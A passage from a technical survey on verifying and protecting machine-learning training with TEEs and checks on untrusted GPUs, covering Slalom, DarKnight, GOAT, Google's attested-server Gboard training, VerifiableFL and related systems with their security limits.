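The error bound assumes exact arithmetic, but GPUs normally use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. Two correctly working machines that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different results, so an exact comparison would reject correct answers. Slalom avoids this by multiplying every input and weight by 256, rounding to a whole number, and then calculating modulo the prime $p = 2^{24} - 3$. For example, 0.3 becomes 77, and −0.3 becomes $p - 77$.

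Whole numbers modulo a prime form a finite field, so every number except zero has an inverse, which the proof of the bound requires. The prime must be larger than the range of values in the network, or results wrap around and decode wrongly. It must also be below $2^{24}$, because single-precision numbers represent whole numbers exactly only up to that size. The conversion reduced accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent in the models that Tramèr and Boneh tested.

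The same arithmetic lets the enclave hide inputs from the GPU, a technique called blinding. Before any data arrives, the enclave draws a random mask $m$ and computes $u = mW$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix. When an input $x$ arrives, the enclave sends the GPU $x + m$. The GPU returns $(x + m)W = xW + u$, and the enclave subtracts $u$ to get $xW$.

Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101, the weight is 3, the input is 5 and the mask is 100. The enclave has already computed $3 \times 100 = 300$, which is 98 modulo 101. It sends the GPU $5 + 100$, which is 4, and the GPU returns $3 \times 4 = 12$. The enclave subtracts 98 to get −86, which is 15 modulo 101, the correct product of 3 and 5. The GPU receives 4 instead of the input, and 4 is equally likely for every possible input.

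The enclave must use each mask only once, because reusing a mask would reveal the difference between the two inputs. Computing $u$ takes as much arithmetic as the product it protects, so blinding lets the enclave do this work when it is less busy but does not reduce it. Attempts to produce masks with less computation have caused leaks. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) shows that one of Slalom's successors, which derives its masks from reusable material, can reveal information about the client's input. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes weaknesses in later systems for language models.

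### Slalom's measured speed

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop processor with SGX and an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU. Compared with running everything in the enclave, Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second with integrity checks, and 4 to 11 times as many with blinding as well. The factor of 6 comes from a version of MobileNet, a small image classifier, that they had modified to suit the method. The standard version gained a factor of 3.6.

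The unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so even the best result was less than half as fast as the GPU alone. SGX had only 128 megabytes of protected memory at the time, while VGG16, the image classifier with the largest gain, needed about 500. Precomputing part of the test reduced the enclave's memory use to 36 megabytes and avoided slow transfers in and out of protected memory. These figures are therefore a poor guide to newer processors, though Tramèr and Boneh found even larger gains on an ordinary CPU without SGX.

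### Why training is harder

Training also consists mostly of matrix products, so Freivalds' test still applies. Each layer needs more products than inference does, because the backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the layer's inputs. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem, mainly because the weights change at every step, which makes anything computed from the old weights useless.

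During inference, the enclave can compute $Wr$ once and use it for every later check. During training, it has to compute $Wr$ again at each step, so the test is worthwhile only if batches are large. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the layer's product for a single example takes a million multiplications, and so does $Wr$, so the test saves no work. For a batch of 100 examples, the product takes 100 million multiplications and the whole test about 1.2 million.

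Using a large batch does not make blinding more efficient. Each of the 100 examples needs its own mask, and multiplying 100 masks by the new weights takes 100 million multiplications, as many as the enclave would need to compute the original product itself.

Converting to whole numbers is also harder, because the size of the weights can change greatly during training. The non-linear steps stay in the enclave, where they soon become the bottleneck. They took only about 1.5 per cent of the computation when Tramèr and Boneh ran VGG16 on a single CPU thread. After *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) moved the products to GPUs, they took half of VGG16's training time and three quarters of ResNet-50's.

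### Blinding without precomputed masks

DarKnight avoids precomputed masks by using several GPUs. The enclave mixes $K$ inputs with one random vector to make $K+1$ coded inputs, and sends each to a different GPU. Because matrix multiplication is linear, the answers form a system of $K+1$ equations. The enclave solves it for the $K$ real results, discarding the random vector's product. Sending one more coded input to another GPU adds a redundant equation, and the enclave detects false answers when the equations are inconsistent. With two inputs, this takes four GPUs. Training needs only the sum of the weight gradients over the batch, which a similar code recovers.

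Training with DarKnight was on average 6.5 times as fast as training in SGX alone, ranging from about 3 times as fast for MobileNetV2 to 11 times for VGG16. Three unprotected GPUs were still 24 to 41 times faster than DarKnight.

The privacy guarantee fails if all the GPUs pool what they receive. Hashemi and colleagues suggest renting them in different regions or from different cloud companies, but this does little for a hospital whose GPUs are all in one provider's building. DarKnight also sends the GPUs each example's error signals uncoded, on the grounds that they contain no sensitive inputs. But in a standard classifier, the error signal at the last layer is the predicted probabilities minus the true answer, so it reveals the example's label.

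### Checking a random sample of steps

If the GPU may see the data and only integrity matters, the enclave can check some training steps and skip the rest. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, have the enclave choose the batches, update the weights and secretly pick steps to verify. If the enclave checks each step with probability $p$ and an attacker corrupts $M$ steps, it catches at least one with probability

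$$1 - (1-p)^M$$

If the enclave checks each training step with probability $p = 0.1$, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of catching an attacker who corrupts 50 steps, but only a 10 per cent chance of catching one who corrupts a single step. GOAT therefore clips every gradient to a narrow range, so that an attacker must corrupt many steps to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). GOAT trained 2 to 20 times as fast as an enclave working alone. For VGG networks, using Freivalds' test on the selected steps made verification roughly twice as fast.

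Ge and colleagues check a sample of training steps to verify differential privacy. A company that trains on personal data may want to leave out the noise that differential privacy requires, because the model would be better without it, and a regulator may want proof that the noise was added. The GPU computes the clipped gradients, while a confidential VM on an AMD processor adds the noise and keeps the official copy of the model. The VM receives each gradient before deciding whether to check that step and before releasing the seed for the noise, so the company cannot choose a gradient that cancels the noise.

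Fine-tuning small language models took 4.4 to 14.9 per cent longer than on an unprotected GPU when one step in ten was checked. Ge and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from a few steps, that training entirely in the VM would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long. Checking so few steps keeps the overhead low but lets some cheating go undetected. In their experiments, 50 forged steps improved the model by less than one point on five of six tasks and by 2.3 points on the sixth, so a company seeking accuracy would gain little. But in their worst-case analysis, the privacy loss could grow by a factor of hundreds if the forged steps all targeted one person, an attack they did not test.

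The VM must also accept small rounding differences when it recomputes gradients in floating point, so a dishonest GPU could push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. Ge and colleagues keep a running total of the differences and stop training when it exceeds a limit. For GPT-2, this caps the hidden changes at roughly the effect of 9.5 fully forged steps, with 95 per cent confidence. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to remove the tolerance for matrix products. It works out how NVIDIA's matrix units round and order their additions, and reproduces their results exactly on a CPU for three GPU generations, including Hopper.

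A TEE can also check the computation after training ends. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) presents AFTUNE, in which the provider publishes hashes of intermediate results during fine-tuning. A TEE later recomputes randomly chosen blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps, so the TEE never needs to hold the whole model.

*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Integrity Verification for Federated Learning with TEEs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies partial offloading to federated learning. Each client's TEE offloads the linear operations to a GPU on the same machine, and the model's owner can verify the training. This was more than 13 times faster than having the TEE itself repeat a sample of the training. That baseline is slower than a GPU, so the figure does not show how much the method slows a client down compared with ordinary training.

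### How the trust differs from a confidential GPU

| | Confidential GPU | Freivalds' test on every product | Random checks of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware the user must trust | The processor and the GPU, with their firmware | The processor and its firmware | The processor and its firmware |
| Whether the host can read training data on the GPU | No, except by physical attacks that NVIDIA excludes | Yes, unless the enclave blinds the inputs | Yes |
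| One false result from the GPU itself | Undetected | Almost certainly detected | Detected only if the enclave checks that step |

Checking the GPU's arithmetic removes the need to trust its maker, the maker's signing keys and its closed-source software. It also catches accidental hardware faults. In the ring all-reduce example, an enclave that recomputed the gradients would have found the false one, which the authentication tags could not detect.

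Confidential GPUs are better at keeping data secret, and Blackwell's encryption slows training far less than DarKnight's blinding does. Slalom and DarKnight also leave the model's weights visible to the GPU. Hiding the weights has proved difficult. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak, which disguises them before sending them out. A hospital that must hide patient records from the host should therefore choose a confidential GPU if it can get one. Random checks suit training on public data, or training by someone who already holds the data but has a reason to cheat.

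Both approaches still depend on the processor's TEE. An attacker who can read the enclave's memory can learn the secret vector $r$ and construct a false product that passes Freivalds' test. Faults that an attacker induces inside the enclave can also corrupt the test itself.

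## Training Gboard's language models in attested servers

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, corrects typing and suggests the next word using small language models trained on what people type. Until recently, phones did most of the training and sent back only model updates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that Google now uses in production. Phones upload encrypted training examples, and TEEs on Google's servers do the training. The largest model so far has 10 million parameters, small enough to train on ordinary processors, so the system needs neither confidential GPUs nor checks on untrusted ones.

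### Why Google moved training off the phone

In the earlier system, the server sent the current model to phones that were charging and on Wi-Fi. The phones computed gradients and returned them through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates. The server then added noise to the sum. Google launched more than thirty Gboard models this way. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Federated Learning in Practice* that the privacy guarantee assumed an honest server. Users could inspect the software on their phones with some effort, but they couldn't check that the server added any noise. For another Android model, Google had also tried having the phones add the noise, but the amounts were too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

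Secure aggregation alone does not stop a dishonest operator from learning a single phone's report, because the operator can invent clients. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe an operator who groups one real phone with many simulated ones that all report zero, so the sum is the real phone's report. Properly scaled noise protects that phone even if every other participant is fake, but the phone needs evidence that the server will add the noise.

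The new system uploads encrypted text from phones, although Google used to present keeping raw data on each device as the point of federated learning, for example in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022). In 2024, Daly, Eichner and colleagues proposed a new definition that drops this condition and instead requires that clients control which programs may use their data and how those programs anonymise the results. Uploading encrypted text can satisfy the new definition, but whether it is as safe as keeping the text on the phone depends on the hardware.

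### From the 2024 design to the Gboard deployment

The 2024 design centred on a "ledger", a program in a TEE that held the decryption keys and counted the uses of each upload. Phones still computed the gradients, but in March 2025 Eichner and colleagues added a version in which the server computes them.

Google used the design to compute statistics before using it for training. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, report that it found 3,600 Indonesian words missing from Gboard's dictionary in two days, where the previous method took weeks. The guarantee was $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ per phone per week, so one phone's data could make any result at most three times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. Against a server that looked at individual reports, the previous method guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 10$ per day, a factor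 of about 22,000.

In October 2025 Google applied the system to transcripts from its Recorder app. A 4-billion-parameter language model sorted them by topic inside a TEE, which released noisy counts. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, give the guarantee as $\varepsilon = 1$ per user. But Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain that the system treated each upload as a separate unit, so the guarantee applies per user only if each user uploads once.

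These jobs made one or two passes over the data. Training takes thousands of rounds, each building on the last, so Google had to add a way to spread the work over several TEEs and resume it after a crash.

### From phone to released model

The ledger is now a service that manages decryption keys and runs on a cluster of TEEs. Each TEE holds a copy of the service's database in memory, and the cluster keeps the copies consistent with Raft, a protocol in which a majority must accept every change. The database contains the decryption keys and a record of each training program's progress. An operator who restarted the whole cluster to wipe the record would also destroy the keys, so the uploads could no longer be decrypted.

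A training run proceeds as follows.

1. Google signs the key service's software and an access policy, which names the program allowed to use the data. It publishes the signatures in Rekor, a transparency log run by an independent non-profit organisation. A transparency log is a public record that anyone can read and that its operator can add to but not alter without detection.
2. The phone downloads the policy, the key service's public key and attestation evidence, and proofs that the log includes both the software and the policy. If a check fails, the phone uploads nothing.
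3. The phone selects training examples, encrypts them and uploads them to ordinary storage. The encryption ties them to the policy, so decryption fails if anyone substitutes another policy. The phone has no further part in the training.
4. After enough uploads have arrived, the operator starts a root TEE. The key service compares the root's firmware, kernel, operating system and application with the policy, and provides decryption keys only if all of them match.
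5. The root runs the approved program. It checks the attestation evidence of other TEEs, the workers, against hashes in the same policy, and sends them shares of the computation over encrypted connections.
6. The program combines the results, adds noise and updates the model. At points set in the program, the root releases a checkpoint, a copy of the current model, to the operator. It can do so only by updating the progress record in the key service at the same time.

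A phone therefore verifies only the key service, which verifies the root, which verifies the workers. This lets Google start the training machines days after the phones have uploaded their data and disconnected. In the reported experiments, training used as few as 14 machines.

### What the access policy fixes

The policy contains the full text of the training program, written in Python, and the expected hashes of the root and worker software. Publishing the policy therefore makes the program public. In an example from Daly and colleagues, the program calculates its own privacy budget and stops with an error if the result exceeds 0.58. Google cannot add another program to the policy after a phone has uploaded its data.

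The operator can load secret parameters or a proprietary processing step while the program runs, and neither appears in the log. This need not weaken the privacy guarantee, because differential privacy limits each person's influence whatever that person's data looks like, even after a secret step has changed it. However, the secret step must process each person's data separately and keep nothing from one person to the next. Eichner and colleagues describe how a step that received many people's data at once could replace everyone's records with copies of one person's, so that noise meant to hide a single contribution would no longer be enough. Auditors therefore have to check that the public program enforces both restrictions.

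### Restarting after a failure

A run can last weeks, so the program regularly saves its progress. The root signs and encrypts the saved state so that only the same program, running in the same software, can resume from it. The operator stores these files and could attempt a rollback attack by supplying an old one.

Daly and colleagues illustrate their defence with a program that runs for 1,000 rounds, saves its state after each round and releases a checkpoint every 10 rounds. If it fails during round 206, a new root may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier. The key service's record identifies the state saved after round 200, when the program last released a checkpoint.

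If the program could resume from round 195, it would reach round 200 again and release a second checkpoint with fresh noise. The operator could then average the two checkpoints to reduce the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, averaging two independent copies reduces it to about 7, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1. Resuming from round 203 carries no such risk, because nothing from rounds 201 to 205 has left the TEEs.

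The record also prevents the operator from running two copies of the program to get two versions of round 210. Both copies can do the computation, but the first to release its checkpoint changes the record. The other copy then has an outdated version of the record, so it cannot release anything.

### Correlated noise

Google trains Gboard's models with DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which correlates the noise added in different rounds. Simpler methods add independent noise $z_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each round $t$. The model accumulates all its updates, so after $t$ rounds its noise has variance $t\sigma^2$. With DP-FTRL, the noise in later rounds cancels some of the earlier noise. A minimal version would add

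$$n_t = z_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\, n_{t-1}$$

in round $t$, starting from $n_1 = z_1$. After two rounds the model contains $n_1 + n_2 = z_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} z_1$, which has variance $1.25\sigma^2$ instead of $2\sigma^2$.

This weakens privacy. An observer can add half of each round's noisy update to the next one, which leaves only the independent noise $z_t$. A phone that contributed one unit in a single round now affects two of these values, one by 1 and the next by ½. The squares of these effects sum to 1.25, so the server must raise the variance of its noise by a factor of 1.25 to give the same protection as before. The variance of the total noise after two rounds is then about $1.56\sigma^2$, which is still less than the $2\sigma^2$ from independent noise. Over many rounds, it settles at about 56 per cent of the variance from independent noise.

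The amount of noise the server needs depends on how far apart a phone's contributions are. If a phone contributes in two consecutive rounds, its effects overlap and become 1, 1½ and ½, whose squares add up to 3.5. If the rounds are further apart, the squares add up to only 2.5, so the server needs less noise. Google's version spreads the cancellation over many rounds, so it works best when each phone takes part rarely and at long intervals.

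The earlier system had little control over how many rounds passed between a phone's contributions. Phones became available when their owners charged them, and Google could only set a minimum interval, such as 144 hours, and count the rounds afterwards. The new program has all the uploads before it starts, so it can use every one before reusing any. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 per round, each phone's upload is used about once every 1,800 rounds.

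Google states privacy budgets in zCDP (zero-concentrated differential privacy). For Gaussian noise the budget is

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest effect that one phone can have over the whole run. A smaller $\rho$ means stronger privacy.

### Results for the Japanese and English models

Daly and colleagues compare the two systems using a Japanese and an English model, each with 6,500 phones per round. The noise multiplier in the table is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the largest contribution the server accepts from one phone in a round.

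| | Earlier system | Attested servers |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: data used in 3,000 rounds | 8.5 million phones, over 38 days | 17.8 million uploads, collected in about six days |
| English model: most rounds for any one phone, out of 5,000 | 8 | 3 |
| English model: fewest rounds between one phone's turns | 561 | 1,822 |
| English model: noise multiplier needed for a budget of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
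| English model in live test: privacy budget | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English model in live test: training time | Two months | Three weeks |

Most of the phones that could have helped train the Japanese model never contributed under the earlier system. Of the 35.5 million available at some point, 20.5 million never received work and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Interruptions rarely stopped phones in the new system, because preparing an upload takes much less time than computing gradients. Training for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each requires 19.5 million contributions. The new program therefore used each upload about 1.1 times on average, while the earlier system used each contributing phone about 2.3 times.

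Google tested the English models live on groups of 3.5 million phones each. With a third of the privacy budget, the model trained in TEEs did about as well as the production model on typing speed and on how often users changed Gboard's suggestions. Daly and colleagues say in their summary that the new system also gives better accuracy, but this test doesn't show that. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the value Google used for earlier models, a standard conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most 8.3 for the old budget and 4.7 for the new one. An $\varepsilon$ of 4.7 still allows one phone's data to make a result about a hundred times as likely, although this is a worst-case bound.

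The improvement comes from having all the data in storage before training begins. A server that stored everyone's text without encryption could use the same schedule and get the same accuracy. The TEEs are meant to make collecting the text acceptable, so the justification for the system depends on how well they protect the text.

Google tested only one configuration for each model, so other configurations may bring further gains. Larger models would probably need GPUs in the workers and faster communication between the workers and the root.

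### Who can check what

Daly and colleagues describe the privacy guarantee as externally verifiable. Anyone can search the log for entries signed with Google's key, read the training programs, rebuild the software from its published source code and compare the hashes, without access to a phone or help from Google. If a phone carries out the checks, the log should contain every program that could process its uploads. This is a large improvement on a server whose code outsiders could not inspect.

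The log exposes a bad policy but does not block it. Phones need only Google's signature to accept a policy, so Google could publish a program that adds too little noise, and phones would send it data until someone noticed. Eichner and colleagues note that phones could also require an independent auditor's signature, but Google's production system did not use this option when they revised their paper in 2025. Daly and colleagues do not mention an audit by anyone outside Google.

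The phone's software is harder to verify. Google publishes the source code for the checks, but Eichner and colleagues explain that this code runs inside apps that may be proprietary and that outsiders may be unable to rebuild exactly. Users therefore have to trust that the app makes the checks before uploading data. They also have to trust the log's operator, because the phone accepts the operator's signed proof without consulting the log. An operator working with Google could sign a proof for an entry that the public never sees.

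Outsiders cannot verify when the key service deletes its keys. Each key has an expiry date, for example after 30 days, which would leave 24 days for training if collection took six. But the key service gets the time from its host. While phones are still uploading, a wrong clock would disrupt collection, because phones reject keys whose dates look wrong. Once collection has finished, the host could hold the clock back so that old keys don't expire. Google therefore describes the time limit as best-effort. Even if the host did this, the key service would release the keys only to approved programs.

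### What the operator still sees

Google can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain. This increases the privacy budget that Google has to report, because hiding who took part in a round would itself protect participants and the same noise would then give a stronger provable guarantee. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads inside a TEE, or having the program request more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some.

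The host can get more information from the length of the encrypted data and other side channels. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, presents a tool that records side-channel traces on AMD's confidential VMs. The researchers applied it to a Google program that, like the word-discovery task, finds frequent entries in users' data. They found that the program's memory and timing behaviour depended on the data in ways that allowed a privacy attack. They did not test the Gboard training program.

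In their other experiment, on a different data service, they let an attacker who was working with the hypervisor supply a small program to run inside the TEE. The program could not send data out directly, but it leaked information through its pattern of resource use at 497 kilobits per second, equivalent to several thousand words of text every second. The experiment is relevant to Gboard because the system lets the operator load a per-user processing step that outsiders cannot read, and Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that such secret components probably make side-channel attacks more effective. The rate could be very different in Google's training software, but the noise in the released model would not stop this kind of leak.

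### If the hardware fails

The uploads stay readable after an ordinary crash because the key service keeps working as long as a majority of its machines are running. If the service loses all its machines, the keys are lost, the uploads become unreadable, and Google has to collect the data again.

A security failure would be much more serious, because an attacker who extracted the keys from the key service could decrypt every upload that depends on them. Deleting the keys later would not help if the attacker had kept copies of both the keys and the encrypted files. Breaking a single processor elsewhere might also be enough. The example policy lists software hashes and minimum firmware versions but not particular machines, so someone with a signing key stolen from a genuine AMD processor could probably forge evidence of an approved root TEE and ask the key service for the decryption keys.

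Eichner and colleagues argue that such a breach would require someone to break the hardware and also get past Google's other security measures. This is reassuring to users who trust Google and worry about outside attackers or a single dishonest employee, but less so to users who want protection from Google as a company, since the hardware is their only barrier. The threat model also has the usual exclusions, including physical attacks, although Google has physical access to the machines in its data centres.

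The earlier system did not rely on TEEs, and it put less data at risk because Google's servers never held the text that people had typed. An operator who defeated secure aggregation would have obtained individual gradients, which carry traces of the text, and one who skipped the noise would have obtained a model that revealed more about its training data. The new system prevents both abuses and lets outsiders check the rules, as long as the TEE hardware is secure. If an attacker broke the hardware's protections, a single run could expose the training examples from 17.8 million uploads.

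Google researchers Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that new side-channel vulnerabilities in TEEs are likely, and they add a cryptographic layer that keeps individual reports encrypted even inside the TEE. This layer covers only statistics, so it doesn't protect Gboard training, where the program has to decrypt each person's examples to compute a gradient.

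## Proving what each participant ran: VerifiableFL

In Google's system, phones verify the server but provide no proof about themselves. One phone that sends a manipulated update in a round of 6,500 can do little harm, because the server limits the size of each contribution. But in a group of four hospitals or banks, each participant does a large share of the training. One of them might skip the step that removes personal details, train on only part of its records to save money, or alter its update before sending it.

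In *ExclaveFL*, Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024) proposed that every participant prove what it did in every round. They renamed the system in a revision of the paper, *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024), but have since gone back to the first name. These researchers, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, had earlier designed the confidential federated learning system in which participants exchange attestation reports as they connect.

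### Why one report per machine is not enough

In that earlier design, each participant runs all its training software in one confidential VM, and the other participants check the VM's report once. The report describes the VM at launch, so it does not cover data that the participant loads later and cannot show whether the VM carried out the cleaning step in round 50.

After the check, the partners accept whatever arrives encrypted under the connection's session key. A hospital that extracts this key from its own VM through a side channel can send a made-up update from an ordinary computer, and the others will believe the attested program produced it.

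### Running code without secrets

Guo and colleagues use exclaves, execution environments that protect integrity but not confidentiality. The host can read everything inside an exclave but cannot change the code or the data. Each training step (cleaning data, training, adding noise, aggregating, updating the model) runs in its own exclave.

When a step finishes, the exclave requests a signed record from the chip's secure processor, a separate unit with its own memory. The record contains hashes of the step's code, each input and each output. The software that carries data between steps stays outside the exclaves, and nobody has to trust it, because any change it makes would alter a hash. This leaves much less code to audit. Guo and colleagues point out that NVFlare, the NVIDIA framework they built on, had three critical vulnerabilities in two years, none of which would have affected their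 exclaves.

Letting a hospital read its own exclave exposes nothing new, since the patient records are its own. But the aggregator's host can read every update it receives, so each hospital has to add noise to its updates before sending them, which reduces accuracy.

As in the earlier design, each hospital commits to its dataset in advance. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing every block of the disk, then hashing those hashes together until a single root hash remains. It combines the root with a random number, so that the result reveals nothing about the contents, and adds the result to the record.

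### One round in the graph

Suppose hospitals A and B are in round 7. The letters below stand for hashes.

| Step | Who runs it | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, once before training | Hospital A | Raw data | $d_A$ |
| Training | Hospital A | Global model $g_7$, dataset $d_A$ | Update $u_A$ |
| Noise | Hospital A | $u_A$ | Noisy update $n_A$ |
| The same three steps | Hospital B | Raw data, $g_7$ | Noisy update $n_B$ |
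| Aggregation | Model provider | $n_A$, $n_B$ | Combined update $s_7$ |
| Model update | Model provider | $s_7$ | Global model $g_8$ |

An auditor, who may be a participant, a regulator or a buyer of the model, first discards any record with an invalid signature. The auditor then links the rest into a graph, with an edge wherever one record's output is another's input:

$$E = \{(y, x) : \mathrm{in}(y) \cap \mathrm{out}(x) \neq \varnothing\}$$

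Each edge runs backwards, from the step $y$ that used the data to the step $x$ that produced it. Starting from $g_8$, the auditor can trace the model through $s_7$, $n_A$ and $u_A$ to the dataset $d_A$ and the previous model $g_7$. Deviations leave different marks:

| Deviation | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Hospital A changes its training code | A code hash that is not on the approved list |
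| Someone alters A's noisy update in transit | An input to aggregation that no record produced, and no edge back to A's noise step |
| Hospital A skips the noise | An edge from aggregation straight to A's training step |
| The provider leaves out hospital B | No edge from aggregation to B's noise step |
| The provider sends B a different model | An input to B's training that does not match $g_7$ |
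| Hospital A resubmits its previous update | An edge from round 7's aggregation to round 6 |
| Hospital A changes its data during training | A value of $d_A$ that differs from the previous round's |
| Hospital A skips the cleaning | A value of $d_A$ that no cleaning record produced |

The fourth row covers an omitted update, which ordinary attestation misses because the aggregator's measurement stays the same. The aggregator's signed record would show one input too few, but the auditor would still not know whether the provider dropped the update or the network lost it.

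When a participant skips adding noise or leaves out a contribution, the remaining records are all valid and only the graph's structure is wrong. The auditor therefore needs to know in advance who should take part, for how many rounds, and with which code.

Under Guo and colleagues' definition, a record proves only that "at least one execution" of the code produced the output. A hospital could therefore run the noise step several times, submit the result it likes best and withhold the other records. No later step refers to the withheld records, so the remaining ones would show no gap.

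The graph exposes cheating but cannot prevent it, and a participant can always refuse to produce records. Auditing requires little computation or storage. In a test with artificial records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, an ordinary four-processor machine verified the signatures and built the graph in 19 seconds, and the records took up 162 megabytes. At that speed, an auditor could check each round before the next one starts.

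Guo and colleagues argue from the graph's structure that an auditor would catch each deviation. They did not test this with a cheating participant. In the abstract of the paper's first version, they wrote that experiments detected a wide range of attacks, but the experiments measured only speed.

### The secrets that remain

Exclaves are meant to hold no secrets, so an attacker using a side channel, which can only reveal data, should learn nothing useful. This removes the session-key attack, since an exclave's partners rely on signed records instead of an encrypted connection. But the signing key must stay secret. Anyone who obtained it could sign a record with any code hash, inputs and outputs, and so produce a false graph with no visible flaws.

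On AMD's processors the secure processor holds this key, and Guo and colleagues argue that side channels on the main processor cannot reach it. The first version of their paper claimed protection even against administrators with physical access. The revised version assumes that nobody will extract keys from the chip, because this takes too much money and expertise. That assumption is generous when the suspected cheat may own the machine, especially after TEE.fail's forged reports. Requiring participants to rent exclaves from a cloud company would keep the chips out of their hands, but everyone would then depend on that company.

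Current hardware also relies on a secret that the design does not allow. An AMD confidential VM uses a shared key to request reports from the secure processor, and anyone who stole the key could request a report containing any claim. Guo and colleagues propose replacing the key with a page of memory that only the exclave and the secure processor can access, which would require AMD to change its firmware.

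Their prototype instead uses a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates a security chip and runs in a more privileged part of the same VM. Guo and colleagues call the resulting guarantees "slightly weaker". This seems too mild, because the virtual TPM keeps its signing key in the VM's memory, where side channels can reach it. The prototype therefore tests the design's speed but not its main security claim.

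GPUs raise the same problem because an H100 and its confidential VM share session keys that the driver holds in memory. An attacker who stole these keys could tamper with training as data moves between the processor and the GPU. The first version of the paper says that a GPU exclave would need the newer TDISP standard, which keeps the keys in hardware.

Removing secrets does not protect against flaws that let a host alter a program directly. The WeSee attack let a malicious hypervisor inject code into an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine, until Linux developers added a fix. Guo and colleagues accept that such flaws would break exclaves too, but consider them rarer than side channels and easier to repair.

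### What the records cost

NVIDIA has its own confidential mode for NVFlare, and NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* lists malicious participants among the threats. Guo and colleagues compared their system with a version of NVFlare that runs each participant in a single confidential VM. Four clients trained for ten rounds on Microsoft Azure. Each client used an H100 for the two GPT-2 models and ordinary processors for the other models.

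| Model | Throughput lost with one confidential VM per participant | Throughput lost with VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | Under 4% | Under 10% |
| MobileBERT | 4% | 5% |
| BERT | 4% | 9% |
| VGG9 | 4% | 9% |
| LeNet | 7% | 11% |

Every model lost less than the 12 per cent that the revised paper gives as its limit. In the first version, LeNet, a tiny image classifier, lost 29 per cent. For the revision, the researchers copied LeNet's small training set four times, which probably explains part of the improvement because longer training spreads out the fixed overhead.

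Signing adds little overhead, at about 4 milliseconds per record. Most of the overhead comes from running each step in a separate VM, which requires transferring the model between them. For GPT-2, coordination and transfers took 17 per cent of the total time. This overhead grows with model size, and the largest model tested had 124 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence of the overhead for models with billions.

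### What happens between input and output

A record identifies the code that the exclave loaded and its input and output data, but it doesn't show that this code alone produced the output. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) make this objection to ExclaveFL and similar systems in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*. Widely used libraries such as PyTorch have had flaws that let an attacker take control of a running program. A participant could exploit such a flaw to overwrite the output inside the exclave, and the record would still contain the approved code hash.

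Their system, EVOLVE, monitors the program as it runs. A modified compiler routes nearly every write to memory, and every call whose target is computed at run time, through a small monitor in the VM's firmware. The monitor keeps four flags, which record whether the requested operation started, whether it finished, and whether any forbidden write or forbidden call occurred. Only the requested operation may write to the output. The hardware then signs the flags with the input and output, and the evidence is valid only if the flags show that the operation started and finished with no forbidden writes or calls. Chantasantitam and colleagues proved mathematically that the monitor's basic checks meet their specifications, but did not prove this for the monitor as a whole.

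EVOLVE is far from ready for a hospital's training run. It handled only inference, with small models on ordinary processors. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so if one training step wrote each of GPT-2's 124 million weights once, the monitoring alone would take about a minute. EVOLVE cannot monitor writes on a GPU, and it would not detect an error in the approved operation itself.

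*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a lighter system for small devices. The training program runs outside the TEE, and a recorder inside Arm's TrustZone (a TEE common in phones and embedded devices) logs the path the program takes and its use of important variables, such as the weights and the learning rate. Each round, the server sends a new nonce that the device must include in its signed log. The server checks the log before it accepts the update, whereas a VerifiableFL auditor might not check until training has finished.

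Unlike the VerifiableFL team, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks. Some redirected the program to a malicious optimiser, and others replaced the finished update. In a simulation with 100 clients training image classifiers, attempts to plant a backdoor never succeeded against Sentinel, but succeeded at least 97.8 per cent of the time against Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The comparison favours Sentinel, because the attacks were variants of ones aimed at Krum and both were of the kind that Sentinel is built to detect.

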